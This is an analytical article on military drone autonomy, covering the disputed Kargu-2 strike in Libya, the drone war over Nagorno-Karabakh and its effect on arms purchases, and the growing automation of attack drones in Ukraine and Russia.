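Analysts questioned whether the drone had acted autonomously and whether this would have been new. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had done so. He also noted that GNA forces had used howitzers and long-range missiles in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute any death to a particular weapon. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations could not see why the story had attracted so much attention, since armies had used loitering munitions for years. She thought the main novelty was that the UN had labelled them "lethal autonomous weapon systems".

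Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that machine learning selected the targets. In response to Franke's objection, he argued that image-recognition software might mistake a child walking down a street for a soldier, whereas older autonomous munitions home in on powerful radar signals, which a child does not emit.

Kallenborn is probably right about what the panel believed, and his point about image recognition explains why a confirmed case would matter. But McDonald's reading is a better guide to what happened, because the panel's belief rests on sources that outsiders can't check.

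### Would it matter legally?

In 2021 the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, published *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* by the international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu. Nasu called the debate over a first robot killing misguided. He thought it more important to ask whether the weapon could comply with the law of armed conflict and whether it had been used lawfully.

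The law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. Nasu argued that commanders could largely avoid this problem by using the weapon only where they expected no civilians and had taken precautions to make sure there were none. But the law also forbids attacks on people who are wounded or surrendering, and retreating troops probably included some. Software might recognise that a soldier has thrown away a rifle, but an injured soldier may be unable to throw one away. Someone who knowingly used a weapon that could not spare such people might in effect be ordering that no prisoners be taken, which is illegal.

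In Nasu's view, the law does not require human judgment at the moment of the strike, and commanders remain accountable for whatever they launch. So an operator who steered a Kargu-2 into a surrendering soldier would break the law, while an autonomous strike on a soldier who was still fighting might be legal.

The argument shows that whether an attack was autonomous and whether it was unlawful are separate questions. The weapon's mode still matters, because an operator watching the video might see raised hands and call off the attack. The ICRC also disagrees with Nasu on what the law should be. In August 2021 it told governments that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, and it recommended banning the use of such weapons against people. Under that proposal, the legality of an attack like the alleged one would depend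 only on the weapon's mode.

### What evidence would settle it

Investigators would need to know both what the weapon could do and what its crew did with it on a particular flight.

| Evidence | What it could show | Difficulty in Libya |
|---|---|---|
| Flight and radio logs | Whether a link was active, and whether anyone marked a target or approved the strike | The aircraft explodes; any copy would be with the crew or its Turkish backers |
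| Software version and settings | Whether the drone could search for and choose targets | Makers can change software later, and a capability is not proof of use |
| Operator testimony | What the crew saw, intended and had orders to do | Crews could implicate themselves or Turkey in a breach of the embargo |
| Wreckage with intact memory | Stored images, target profiles and code | Little may survive a successful strike, and armies rarely preserve a battlefield |

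Witnesses on the ground could not have told whether the drone was attacking on its own because, as Kallenborn put it, a Kargu-2 in autonomous use "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Photographs of debris can identify the type of weapon, as they did for the Chinese missile in 2019, but they seldom show who or what chose the target. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that even taking the weapon apart may not show clearly what it can do.

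The panel was also poorly placed to collect such evidence. Because of the pandemic, it did not reach Libya until late November 2020, months after the front had moved. Turkey gave it no detailed information on arms supplies, and the liaison officer for Haftar's army did not answer its letters. Turkey had little reason to cooperate, since any record detailed enough to clear it of using an autonomous weapon would also have confirmed that it had supplied weapons illegally.

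### What the campaign did show

The panel concluded that drones, together with good intelligence, "turned the tide" for the GNA. The best-documented were reusable aircraft such as the TB2, whose remote crews choose the targets. These aircraft launched strikes as well as finding targets for artillery, and eventually helped to destroy the Pantsirs that had earlier shot them down easily.

They had help. Turkish frigates and guns kept Haftar's aircraft away, jammers disabled his small drones, and Turkish advisers planned the operations. Losses were still heavy. Drone Wars' *Libyan war sees record number of drones brought down to earth* counted 14 large drones that crashed or were shot down in Libya in April and May 2020, compared with a worldwide average of two or three a month over the previous decade. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Losses Impact Turkey’s Fighting in Libya* reports that both sides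 used loitering munitions, a type of expendable drone, that April. The GNA's advance then stalled after Russia sent fighter aircraft to Haftar's side in May. This suggests that remotely flown drones can help change a campaign if the force using them also has air defences, jamming and competent staff.

The Kargu-2 passage also influenced the debate about a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called on governments to respond to it, and UNIDIR urged them to study the incident before a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that December. The ICRC now uses the passage to teach law, with a disclaimer that the facts in its cases may not always be proven.

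UNIDIR's commentary acknowledges that nobody can say whether the strike was autonomous, and suggests that the drones could probably recognise moving objects but not make more complex decisions. Yet it calls their use "proof" that armed forces will deploy such technology before it is reliable, which does not follow if the crews steered the drones by hand. Its argument that any treaty would need a way to verify how a weapon was used is stronger, because the Libyan case shows how hard that is even for investigators with a UN mandate.

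### Better-documented cases since

A later claim comes from Ukraine. In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that ten quadcopters flew to the front and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they were to find and attack anything in a set area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed.

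This claim is more specific than the panel's, because someone with apparent knowledge of the test describes both the mode and the result. But it is an inference that the autonomous drones killed anyone. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones sent to inspect the area found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and on a busy front something else could have killed them. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) takes its title from the New Scientist headline, so the magazine that brought the Libyan report to public attention in 2021 now dates the first such killing to Ukraine.

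The evidence is much stronger for a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that Ukrainian investigators had examined the wreckage of the drone, a Molniya, and of others of the same type. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, according to Meduza (2026). Some had failed to explode, and their Nvidia computers held unencrypted images and code. The investigators worked out from these that the software could recognise propane tanks, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

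This kind of physical evidence is missing for Libya, though it comes from one side in the war. The readable data came from drones that had not exploded, so investigators have to assume that the drone that killed three people ran the same software. Nvidia notes that its chips have many uses, but the missing antennas make remote control during the final part of the flight very unlikely. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

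Even in this case, the drone probably did not choose to attack people. The Insider reports that Russian operators had picked the petrol station and that the software selected a target there during the final approach. The drone then failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the station.

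## Did the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war make others buy?

In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in a 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that other countries recognise as Azerbaijani but that Armenians had controlled since a war in the early 1990s. Azerbaijan released many videos of drones destroying Armenian vehicles, and some commentators called the drones a "magic bullet". The war probably persuaded some governments to buy similar weapons. The number is hard to estimate because similar footage had come out of Syria and Libya months earlier, and far more came out of Ukraine from 2022.

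### From watching a war to placing an order

A demonstration effect occurs when seeing a weapon used in war changes what other armed forces buy or do. *Cultural foundations of military diffusion* (2006) names these effects and cross-border social networks as ways news of military practices spreads. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz separates learning by watching from learning by direct contact, using suicide bombing as his example. Hamas members learned by direct contact when Hezbollah trained them in Lebanon in 1992. Hamas also imitated the suicide vest of the Tamil Tigers, a Sri Lankan group, after only hearing reports of it, and a demonstration effect likewise requires no direct contact.

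Horowitz uses the term "demonstration point" for the moment when the first force to master an innovation reveals its full potential. Other states face pressure to respond from that point, which may come long after the technology first appears. British tanks attacked at Cambrai in 1917, but Germany first showed what tanks could do together with radios and aircraft in its campaigns at the start of the Second World War.

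For a war to change other armed forces, someone has to use the weapon, and outsiders have to see the result, draw a lesson from it, spend money and then fight differently. Any of these steps can fail. Outsiders may see only what the winner chooses to publish. They may misread it, or conclude that they need better air defences rather than drones. A government may want the weapon but lack the adoption capacity to use it. Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and willing members in the 1990s, but Horowitz recounts that it still sent operatives to Hezbollah to learn how to carry out a large suicide attack. A force that buys drones may use them only to patrol a border.

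Outsiders saw the results in this war mainly through Azerbaijan's strike videos. Barrie and colleagues describe the videos as part of an information campaign meant to suggest that Azerbaijan had superior technology and was bound to win. Drones film their targets anyway, so each successful strike also produced footage that advertised the drone, which a howitzer strike would not have done. Inkstick's *Unmaking Modern Strategy Part I*, about Ukraine in 2022, asks whether drones attract attention because they are innovative or merely because they supply shareable footage. The same question applies to the attention that the 2020 videos drew.

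### How Azerbaijan used its drones

Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 and targeted Armenian air defences first. According to *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), it had turned Soviet-era An-2 light aircraft into decoys, about 60 of which were at one airport in late August. Armenian crews revealed their positions when they switched on their radars to track the decoys, and Azerbaijan struck the radars with radar-homing missiles and loitering munitions. TB2 drones hit other air-defence vehicles. Azerbaijan also had a Turkish jamming system, though Barrie and colleagues are unsure how much it contributed.

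Calcara and colleagues put Azerbaijan's stock of Israeli loitering munitions at 50 Harops, 100 SkyStrikers and 80 Orbiter 1Ks, but could not establish how many TB2 drones it had. Within two weeks Armenia had reportedly lost 60 air-defence systems. Loitering munitions destroyed one of them, a long-range S-300, near the village of Shushikend. Azerbaijan then used its drones against artillery, reserves and supply lines, either to strike them directly or to locate them for its gunners.

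Hecht (2022) notes in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* that Azerbaijan had used Israeli loitering munitions in skirmishes since 2016. After four days of fighting in July 2020, an Armenian general boasted that his forces had destroyed more than a dozen of them. The only change Hecht sees in Azerbaijan's arsenal by September was the TB2, a drone that could hit targets from up to 8 km away. A loitering munition has to fly right up to its target, so Armenian gunners may have been able to cope with it but not with the TB2. Hecht's other explanation is that the Armenians had become complacent because Azerbaijan used few munitions in the earlier skirmishes.

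JNS quotes the CNAS finding that loitering munitions, available since the late 1980s, "only gained significant international interest" after Azerbaijan's success in 2020. Occasional strikes in the same place over the previous four years had attracted little notice, which fits the idea of a demonstration point well.

### Counting the destroyed equipment

Neither government published reliable figures. By 7 October Azerbaijan claimed to have destroyed 61 air-defence targets. Two days later it cut the total to 27, and after the war President Ilham Aliyev's final list included 73.

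The best independent count comes from Oryx, which collected public photographs and videos of destroyed Armenian equipment and recorded whether a drone, another weapon or an unknown weapon had destroyed each item. Hecht found that these images covered nearly 60% of the equipment on Aliyev's list. Drones had destroyed 563 of the items shown, or 75%, and therefore provably destroyed almost 45% of the claimed total.

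The true share could be higher, because some drone strikes may have gone unpublished. But the 75% cannot be applied to all Armenian losses, because drone hits are filmed far more often than artillery hits. Azerbaijan also published no misses, so the videos cannot show how often strikes succeeded. It is often unclear which aircraft made a strike. TB2s filmed most of the published videos, including some of attacks by loitering munitions, so viewers may have credited the TB2 with hits by Israeli weapons.

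Of the 563 items that drones provably destroyed, 38% were artillery, 28% were trucks, and 22% were tanks and other armoured fighting vehicles. Most of these strikes fell behind the front line. The total comes to about 13 items a day over the 44-day war. Hecht gets 22 a day by assuming that drones also caused 75% of the losses nobody photographed, and he considers neither rate overwhelming.

Azerbaijan's own drone losses are just as disputed. Armenia claimed to have shot down 264 drones but offered no evidence. Barrie and colleagues count at least 22 destroyed and four captured. Calcara and colleagues also count 26 losses, including 11 Harops and only two TB2s.

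### Did drones decide the war?

Many observers thought it did. Hecht quotes an Israeli study that called the war the first "postmodern" conflict because uncrewed aircraft wore down a conventional army until Azerbaijani troops could advance easily. A German military institute concluded that Germany's forces "would have hardly stood a chance" against such an opponent.

Calcara and colleagues wrote the most thorough rebuttal. Two of them, Andrea and Mauro Gilli, had doubted in 2016 that drones would spread quickly. The team examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and found that drones did not reliably get through air defences, help the weaker side or make close combat unnecessary.

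Air defences had shot down some of the same types of drone in Libya and Syria. The authors argue that the drones did better in Nagorno-Karabakh because Armenia's defences were weak. Most of its missile systems dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and some could not detect small targets. Others could detect the drones but not reach them, and had no good way to pass the information to a system that could. According to Hecht, the only real threat to the TB2 was the Russian-made Tor. Armenia apparently had six Tors and sent them out alone, so they could not protect one another. Azerbaijan watched one from a safe distance until its crew folded the antenna and drove into a garage, then destroyed it by attacking the garage with several loitering munitions. Later in the war Armenia brought in more modern missiles and Russian jammers, and the drones lost some of their advantage.

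Azerbaijan was also much stronger than Armenia. The two countries spent roughly the same on defence in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion a year and Armenia $638 million. Azerbaijan had Turkish advisers and equipment too. Armenia had only a few small drone models and resorted to ballistic missiles, which suggests that drones were not a cheap way for a weak army to catch up.

Infantry fought the decisive battle. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to the hilltop city of Shusha, where they fought some 2,000 Armenian troops at close range. Fog prevented drones from supporting them. Armenia accepted a ceasefire soon after the city fell. At least 2,900 Azerbaijani soldiers died in the war, compared with almost 4,000 Armenians dead or missing, so Azerbaijan's infantry still suffered heavy losses despite the drones.

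This is convincing evidence that drones did not win the war alone, but weaker evidence that Azerbaijan could have won without them. Hecht, who is just as critical of the hype, thinks Azerbaijan would not have had the same success without drones. Whelan, in *The 2020 Nagorno Karabakh War*, asks whether the war was a revolution or a reminder of the old principle that armies suffer when the enemy controls the air above them. Hecht's account supports the second view, since he argues that a good conventional air force would have done at least as well.

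But few countries have a good conventional air force. RUSI's *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* calls Azerbaijan's method "far from revolutionary" because it resembled an American doctrine from the Cold War. RUSI did find it noteworthy that Azerbaijan, whose defence budget it put at under $2 billion, could strike accurately far behind the front. Hecht likewise thinks that advanced air forces had little to learn from the war, but that a state that cannot afford such an air force could now buy some of its capabilities. *The drone revolution?* criticises the debate for leaving little room between believers and sceptics. Even if the sceptics are right about how Azerbaijan won, a government with ten old fighter jets can have good reason to order TB2s.

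### Orders before and after autumn 2020

If the war caused new purchases, orders should rise after it and not before, and at least some buyers should give it as a reason. The timing is hard to interpret because demand was already growing. Ukraine had acquired Turkish TB2 drones in 2019, and Libya's Government of National Accord was flying them the same year. In June 2020 the trade press reported that Azerbaijan planned to buy armed drones from Turkey. A month later Britain's defence secretary praised Turkey's drones in Libya and its jammers in Syria as "game changing". Anyone following those wars closely may have seen how effective the drones were in the spring of 2020, months before the Nagorno-Karabakh war began.

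Other countries had obtained armed drones without following Azerbaijan's example. In November 2020, days after the ceasefire, *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann 2020) already named Nigeria, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the users, and its title attributes the spread to China.

| What changed | Before | After | What else could explain it |
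|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign users of the TB2 (Oryx and others) | At least three, including Azerbaijan | Four new ones in 2021, at least nine in 2022 | Syria and Libya earlier in 2020; Ukraine from February 2022; orders placed long before delivery |
| Drone transfers to Africa (CNAS data in JNS) | About two a year, 1995–2019 | Nearly 13 a year, January 2020 to September 2023 | The later period starts nine months before the war |
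| Turkish arms exports to Africa (Tank and colleagues) | Not given | Up by more than 700% in 2021 | Covers all arms, not only drones |

The most useful period is the 15 months between the ceasefire in November 2020 and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Poland announced its TB2 order in May 2021, and its defence minister, Mariusz Błaszczak, said the aircraft had proved itself in wars in eastern Europe and the Middle East. Ukraine's first known TB2 strike came that October, so he presumably meant Nagorno-Karabakh when he referred to eastern Europe. This is about as close as a buyer has come to naming the war as a reason, but he also mentioned the Middle East, and ministers like to describe a purchase as battle-tested whatever the real motive.

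From 2022 onward, the effect of the Nagorno-Karabakh war on drone purchases can't be separated from that of the war in Ukraine. CNAS found that six countries acquired military drones for the first time in 2022 and that all six bought TB2s. Some had probably opened talks in 2021, but in 2022 the news was full of TB2 strikes in Ukraine. Lawfare notes that members of the public raised money to buy more TB2s for Ukraine. Horowitz has since said on the CFR podcast *Autonomous Ukraine* that the war there revealed an era of "mass", in which armies use drones by the million. An army that orders thousands of cheap attack drones today is more likely to be following Ukraine's example than Azerbaijan's.

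Tank and colleagues credit Turkey's success with buyers to quick delivery and low prices as well as combat performance. A rise after 2020 may also have nothing to do with the war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) report in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 107 in 2021. Cheap commercial drones are a far more likely cause of that increase than the war, even though the timing fits.

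The evidence is thinner for loitering munitions. CNAS reports that sales have accelerated, but the published summary gives only totals for 1995 to 2023, so it does not show whether the rise began in 2021 or 2022. Armenia had a small loitering munition of its own during the war, and later displayed one resembling the Harop, which had helped Azerbaijan defeat it. This is suggestive, but Armenian soldiers had learned about the Harop by being attacked with it, which is much more direct than learning from a video.

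The war also moved money towards defence against drones. Barrie and colleagues write that Armenia's failure prompted many countries to redouble their efforts to counter drones. The Moscow Times (2020) carried a warning in December that drones were spreading much faster than the defences designed to stop them. According to the same analysis, the United States looks for "defining conflicts", such as the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, to guide its investments. A country can therefore take the war seriously without buying attack drones.

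The war probably brought forward some of the TB2 orders placed in 2021 and made loitering munitions better known. Dated procurement papers would be better evidence than sales totals, especially if they showed that a government had no plans for such weapons in August 2020 but had budgeted for them a year later.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

In the 2020 war, only Azerbaijan used armed drones. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, which had both bought drones abroad, used them against each other. India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and the fighting lasted until a ceasefire on 10 May. Pakistan's military said on 8 May that it had shot down 25 of India's Harops. India said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones against 36 places in a single night, and tentatively identified some of the wreckage as the Songar, a small armed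 drone from Turkey. Both governments had reason to exaggerate the attacks they had stopped.

The case of India and Pakistan shows how far such weapons had spread, but it is poor evidence that the 2020 war led others to buy them. India already had Harops before the war. Pakistan bought its TB2s from Turkey after being disappointed by Chinese missiles, so it had a reason to buy them apart from the war.

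India may have copied some of Azerbaijan's methods. On 8 May it announced that it had attacked Pakistani air-defence radars, as Azerbaijan had done with loitering munitions at the start of the 2020 war. But the makers of the Harop, a loitering munition, designed it to attack such radars, so the two armies could easily have arrived at the same plan separately.

### Buying the drone and keeping the operator

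Even where the war led to purchases, buyers did not necessarily accept less human oversight, because people chose most of the targets in 2020. A remote crew operates the TB2, and Hecht says one of its advantages is that a pilot in an office can survey the ground calmly and hand over to someone rested when tired. The SkyStriker and the Orbiter 1K carry cameras, and Barrie and colleagues list no radar seeker for either. Hecht also notes that neither side used swarms.

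The attacks on air defences are a possible exception. The Harop can home in on radar signals, so it could have picked out a radar that had just switched on to track a decoy. Calcara and colleagues list the Harpy, which in its basic mode attacks without human approval, among the weapons that destroyed Armenian S-300s, but they leave it out of their list of Azerbaijan's drones. If Azerbaijani crews relied on radar homing, the weapon would have chosen the individual radar. As in Libya, images of the strikes cannot show whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

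*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that human pilots also fly most of the drones in Ukraine. In an article on the effects of drones in that war, Kunertova finds that the fighting has made armed drones more politically acceptable. But voters and ministers can accept armed drones without accepting drones that pick their own targets.

The Nagorno-Karabakh war did offer one reason to rely less on a drone's operator, because the radio link between them was weak. Calcara and colleagues say that a Russian jamming system was very effective when Armenia used it late in the war. Hecht cites a report that jamming or false signals brought down nine Azerbaijani drones that had flown too close to a Russian base in Armenia. A drone that can finish its attack without a link is harder to stop in this way. People could hardly have learned this from the strike videos, because a drone that had lost its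 link could not send video.

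## Why has the war in Ukraine given machines more of the attack?

Jamming is the main reason. The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by video over a radio link, and in Ukraine that link often fails in the last few hundred metres before the target. Software that can fly this last stretch lets the attack continue. Ukraine is also short of soldiers and skilled pilots, which helps explain why it keeps automating its drones even though crews have found other ways around jamming. By late 2026 both armies were using drones that finish an attack by themselves once a person has marked the target. Reports from both sides also describe drones that find their own targets, but it is unclear how often crews use them.

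### Where the link breaks

Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 m, Kateryna Bondar reports in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, 2025). Her study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Larger stations disrupt links over much wider areas. A drone heading for a protected tank may therefore have a good connection for several kilometres and lose it just before impact. At 100 km/h it covers the last 300 m in about 11 seconds, but with nobody steering, it can easily miss.

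The link can also fail without enemy jamming. Hills and buildings block radio waves, especially when a drone drops low to attack. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, acknowledged that Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones. The video may also reach the pilot two or three seconds late. A truck driving at 80 km/h covers 44 to 67 m in that time, so even a pilot with a clear picture may aim at a spot the truck has already left.

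### What a person gives up at each step

The mildest remedy for jamming is to have the drone hold a steady course. VGI-9, which manufacturers told CSIS is one of the most widely used guidance systems in Ukraine, has a cruise-control mode that keeps the drone's height, speed and direction constant while the link to the pilot is down. The pilot takes over again beyond the jammed area and still makes every decision about the target.

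With terminal guidance, software takes over more of the attack. Joanna Kakissis watched a test outside Kyiv for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). A pilot flew an unarmed FPV drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law towards a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car on his screen and let go of the control stick after a red flash confirmed that the software had locked on. The drone then flew itself to the car.

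A person still chooses the target in such an attack, but nobody can call it off if the link fails after lock-on. This matters more when the autonomous flight is longer. The Fourth Law's software flies the last 500 m, which takes about 18 seconds at 100 km/h. Another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, told CSIS that its product can operate autonomously from up to 3 km away. At the same speed, that flight would take nearly two minutes, during which the situation could change.

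The next step is target recognition, in which software searches the video and marks possible targets for a person to approve. CSIS found that such software had increased the distance at which drones recognise targets in combat from 300 m to an average of 1 km. A speaker in an article by Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, praises AI that can spot a target a kilometre away when the operator may not see it at all. But an operator who cannot make out the object on the screen can approve the strike only by trusting the software.

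At the last step, people set the area and the types of target before launch, and the drone finds and attacks something that matches. The Israeli Harpy works the same way, except that it finds targets by their radar signals instead of with a camera.

| Step | What the machine takes over | What people no longer do | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding course | Flying straight through a jammed area | Steer for a time | Target, approval and timing |
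| Terminal guidance | The final approach | Call off the strike, if the link is down | Which target to attack |
| Recognition with approval | Searching and suggesting targets | Look over the whole scene themselves | Whether to attack a suggested target |
| Search and attack | Choosing and striking a target | Pick the target or approve the strike | Area, target types and launch |

A drone can skip steps, and an army can also go back, as Russia did when it gave the Geran a video link.

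### How many drones does it take to score a hit?

The best-known figures on terminal guidance come from CSIS, which put the success rate of drone strikes at around 10–20% without autonomous navigation and 70–80% with it. If every drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, a crew needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. For a 90% or better chance of at least one hit, it needs enough drones, *n*, that (1 − *p*)ⁿ is 0.1 or less.

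| Chance that one drone hits | Average drones per hit | Drones needed for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (low figure without guidance) | 10 | 22 |
| 20% (high figure without guidance) | 5 | 11 |
| 30% (skilled pilot, low figure) | 3.3 | 7 |
| 50% (skilled pilot, high figure) | 2 | 4 |
| 70% (low figure with guidance) | 1.4 | 2 |
| 80% (high figure with guidance) | 1.25 | 2 |

The last column assumes that each attempt is independent. But a jammer that stops one piloted drone will probably stop the next, so a crew without guidance may need even more drones.

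On these figures, guidance cuts the number of drones needed per hit by a factor of 3.5 to 8. CSIS puts the improvement at "three to four times", which fits only if 20% of unguided drones hit. Elsewhere it says a crew needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which implies that 11–13% of unguided drones hit.

AI guidance seems to help novice drone pilots much more than experts. CSIS reports that missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time. Kirichenko (2025) uses the higher range as his baseline and says AI raises accuracy to about 80%, which would cut the drones needed per hit by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.7.

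Nobody appears to have published measurements that support these numbers. Bondar says that interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on the 10–20% and 70–80% figures. These people know the front well, but some of them sell the systems, and they may have agreed partly because they had all heard the same numbers. An earlier news report, GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, gave 80% as the rate that new drones could achieve if successful, so a similar figure was already circulating as a forecast.

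It is also unclear whether the 70–80% success rate covers all launches or only drones that got close enough to lock on. If it covers only those that locked on, the true rate per launch could be much lower. For example, if half of all drones crash, get shot down or never find a target, a 75% success rate after lock-on would mean that 37.5% of launches end in a hit, or about 2.7 drones per hit. A hit also doesn't always destroy the target. Drone operators told CSIS that guided drones strike within a "reasonable" distance of their aim point, which is enough to hit a tank but not necessarily its weakest spot. This may be why Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes the new weapons as often less precise than a skilled pilot.

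A fair test would randomly assign guided and unguided drones to the same crews, send them against similar targets and count every launch. Ukraine may have run such tests privately. Even if the published hit rates are too high, guidance could easily be worth its price. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100. If a drone costs $500 without it, a crew with a 15% hit rate spends about $3,300 per hit. Adding a $100 module and raising the hit rate to only 37.5% would cut this to $1,600. However, an expert who already hits half the time spends $1,000 per hit and would gain nothing from a module that hit no more often.

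### Ukraine's guidance modules

Since at least mid-2023, Russia and Ukraine have put more effort into machine vision, software that interprets camera images, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, only about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year.

In June 2025 the institute found that neither army was yet fielding AI drones at scale, as Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reported. Ukraine said that AI took over when drones lost their signal during its surprise attack on Russian air bases that month. Parked bombers at a known air base are about the easiest case for such software, because people have chosen the targets in advance and few civilian objects look similar.

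Ukrainian firms mostly sell guidance as an add-on. A typical module is smaller than a bar of soap and fits several types of drone. When Bondar wrote, dozens of manufacturers were fitting The Fourth Law's module. By October 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were using the company's own drone, according to NPR.

*Ukranian Drones*, which appears to reproduce the New York Times investigation, describes a Ukrainian strike in which a drone steered itself into a building after piloted drones had missed. A soldier named Lipa aimed a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, at a building that Russian soldiers were thought to be using, then flipped a switch to hand over control. The drone lost its connection on the way down but kept adjusting its course and hit an outside wall. It was unclear whether the strike had harmed anyone. This was terminal guidance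 because Lipa had chosen the building, though he could no longer have stopped the attack.

Ukraine says that the number of strikes using AI rose tenfold in 2026, according to a Financial Times report that InternetUA summarised that September. This is the newest figure, but the summary does not define an AI strike, which could mean anything from software that helps an analyst find a tank to a drone that attacks by itself. It also gives no starting number, so AI strikes could still be a small share of the total. If they had made up 0.5% of strikes, a tenfold rise would bring them to about 5%. The same report says that going from spotting a target to a possible attack took around 20 minutes early in the war, and that some stages now take less than two minutes or even seconds.

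Long-range drones differ in that they use autonomy mainly to navigate. The Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, has to cross a strip of jamming about 60 km wide along the border. Such drones can follow a route of more than 1,000 points and work out their position by comparing the ground below with stored images. But an operator told CSIS that he receives a 15- to 20-page document about each target and mission, and CSIS found that the final approach was still mainly manual. So although these drones fly themselves for hundreds of kilometres, people may have studied their targets far more closely than an FPV pilot could study a truck.

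### Russia's Lancet, V2U and Geran

Russia has followed a similar path, though most of the evidence comes from Ukrainians examining wreckage or from Russian publicity. The Lancet is a loitering munition whose operator normally picks the target by video. Its maker, ZALA, advertised it before the war as able to find and hit targets autonomously. From 2023, some Russian strike videos showed a message that the weapon had locked on to its target. The Lancet could have steered itself over the final approach to a target its operator had chosen, so the message does not show that it found the target itself.

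Ukraine's military intelligence reported in June 2025 that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, could search for and select targets by itself, and that Russia was using it in the Sumy region. If the description is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon, though it is unclear how many have chosen their own targets in combat.

Russia has added both radio links and image recognition to its Geran drones. It may want both so that an operator can control the drone while the link works and software can take over when it fails. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that AI was partly integrated into drones attacking Ukrainian cities by 2025. This could mean that the AI helped the drones navigate but did not choose their targets.

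The strongest evidence that Russia has used software to select targets is still the Molniya attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The attack falls between the last two steps in the table above, because people chose the place and the machine then chose the exact target.

### Several drones at once

In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS calls it the first fully unmanned operation. People controlled all the machines remotely, though, so using many drones together does not by itself reduce human oversight.

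The war has created a shortage of pilots' attention. Pilots struggle to run more than five drones at once, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). Newser reports that Pasika, made by the Ukrainian firm Sine Engineering, lets one operator manage dozens. Automated flying makes this possible, so a unit short of pilots has an obvious reason to use it.

In a true swarm, the drones would share information and divide the work among themselves. CSIS found only small experiments of this sort by early 2025. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian soldiers were using software from the company Swarmer in real attacks, usually with one reconnaissance drone and two others that dropped small bombs. Soldiers set the target area and approved the attack, and the drones worked out their routes and which would strike first. Euromaidan Press quotes experts who call even teamwork on this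 scale an impressive step. This teamwork removes less human judgement than the word "swarm" suggests, because deciding which of two drones drops its bomb first matters much less than deciding whether to bomb.

The unconfirmed "Terminator mode" test near Chasiv Yar would be a far bigger step, because no person would have approved any of the ten drones' strikes.

Automation has also reached ground vehicles. In 2025, CSIS described autonomous navigation for ground robots as largely unexplored. In December 2026, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* reported that a Ukrainian brigade and the company TENCORE had tested such a system during a combat mission. The system handles navigation, so the test doesn't show that a ground robot chose what to shoot.

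### What slows the change

The price of guidance modules does fairly little to slow their adoption, but fitting and maintaining them takes work. CSIS reports that adapting ZIR's kit to a new type of drone can take several weeks to a month. Many cheap drones also carry analogue cameras, which units may have to replace with digital ones. The software needs frequent retraining too, as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys.

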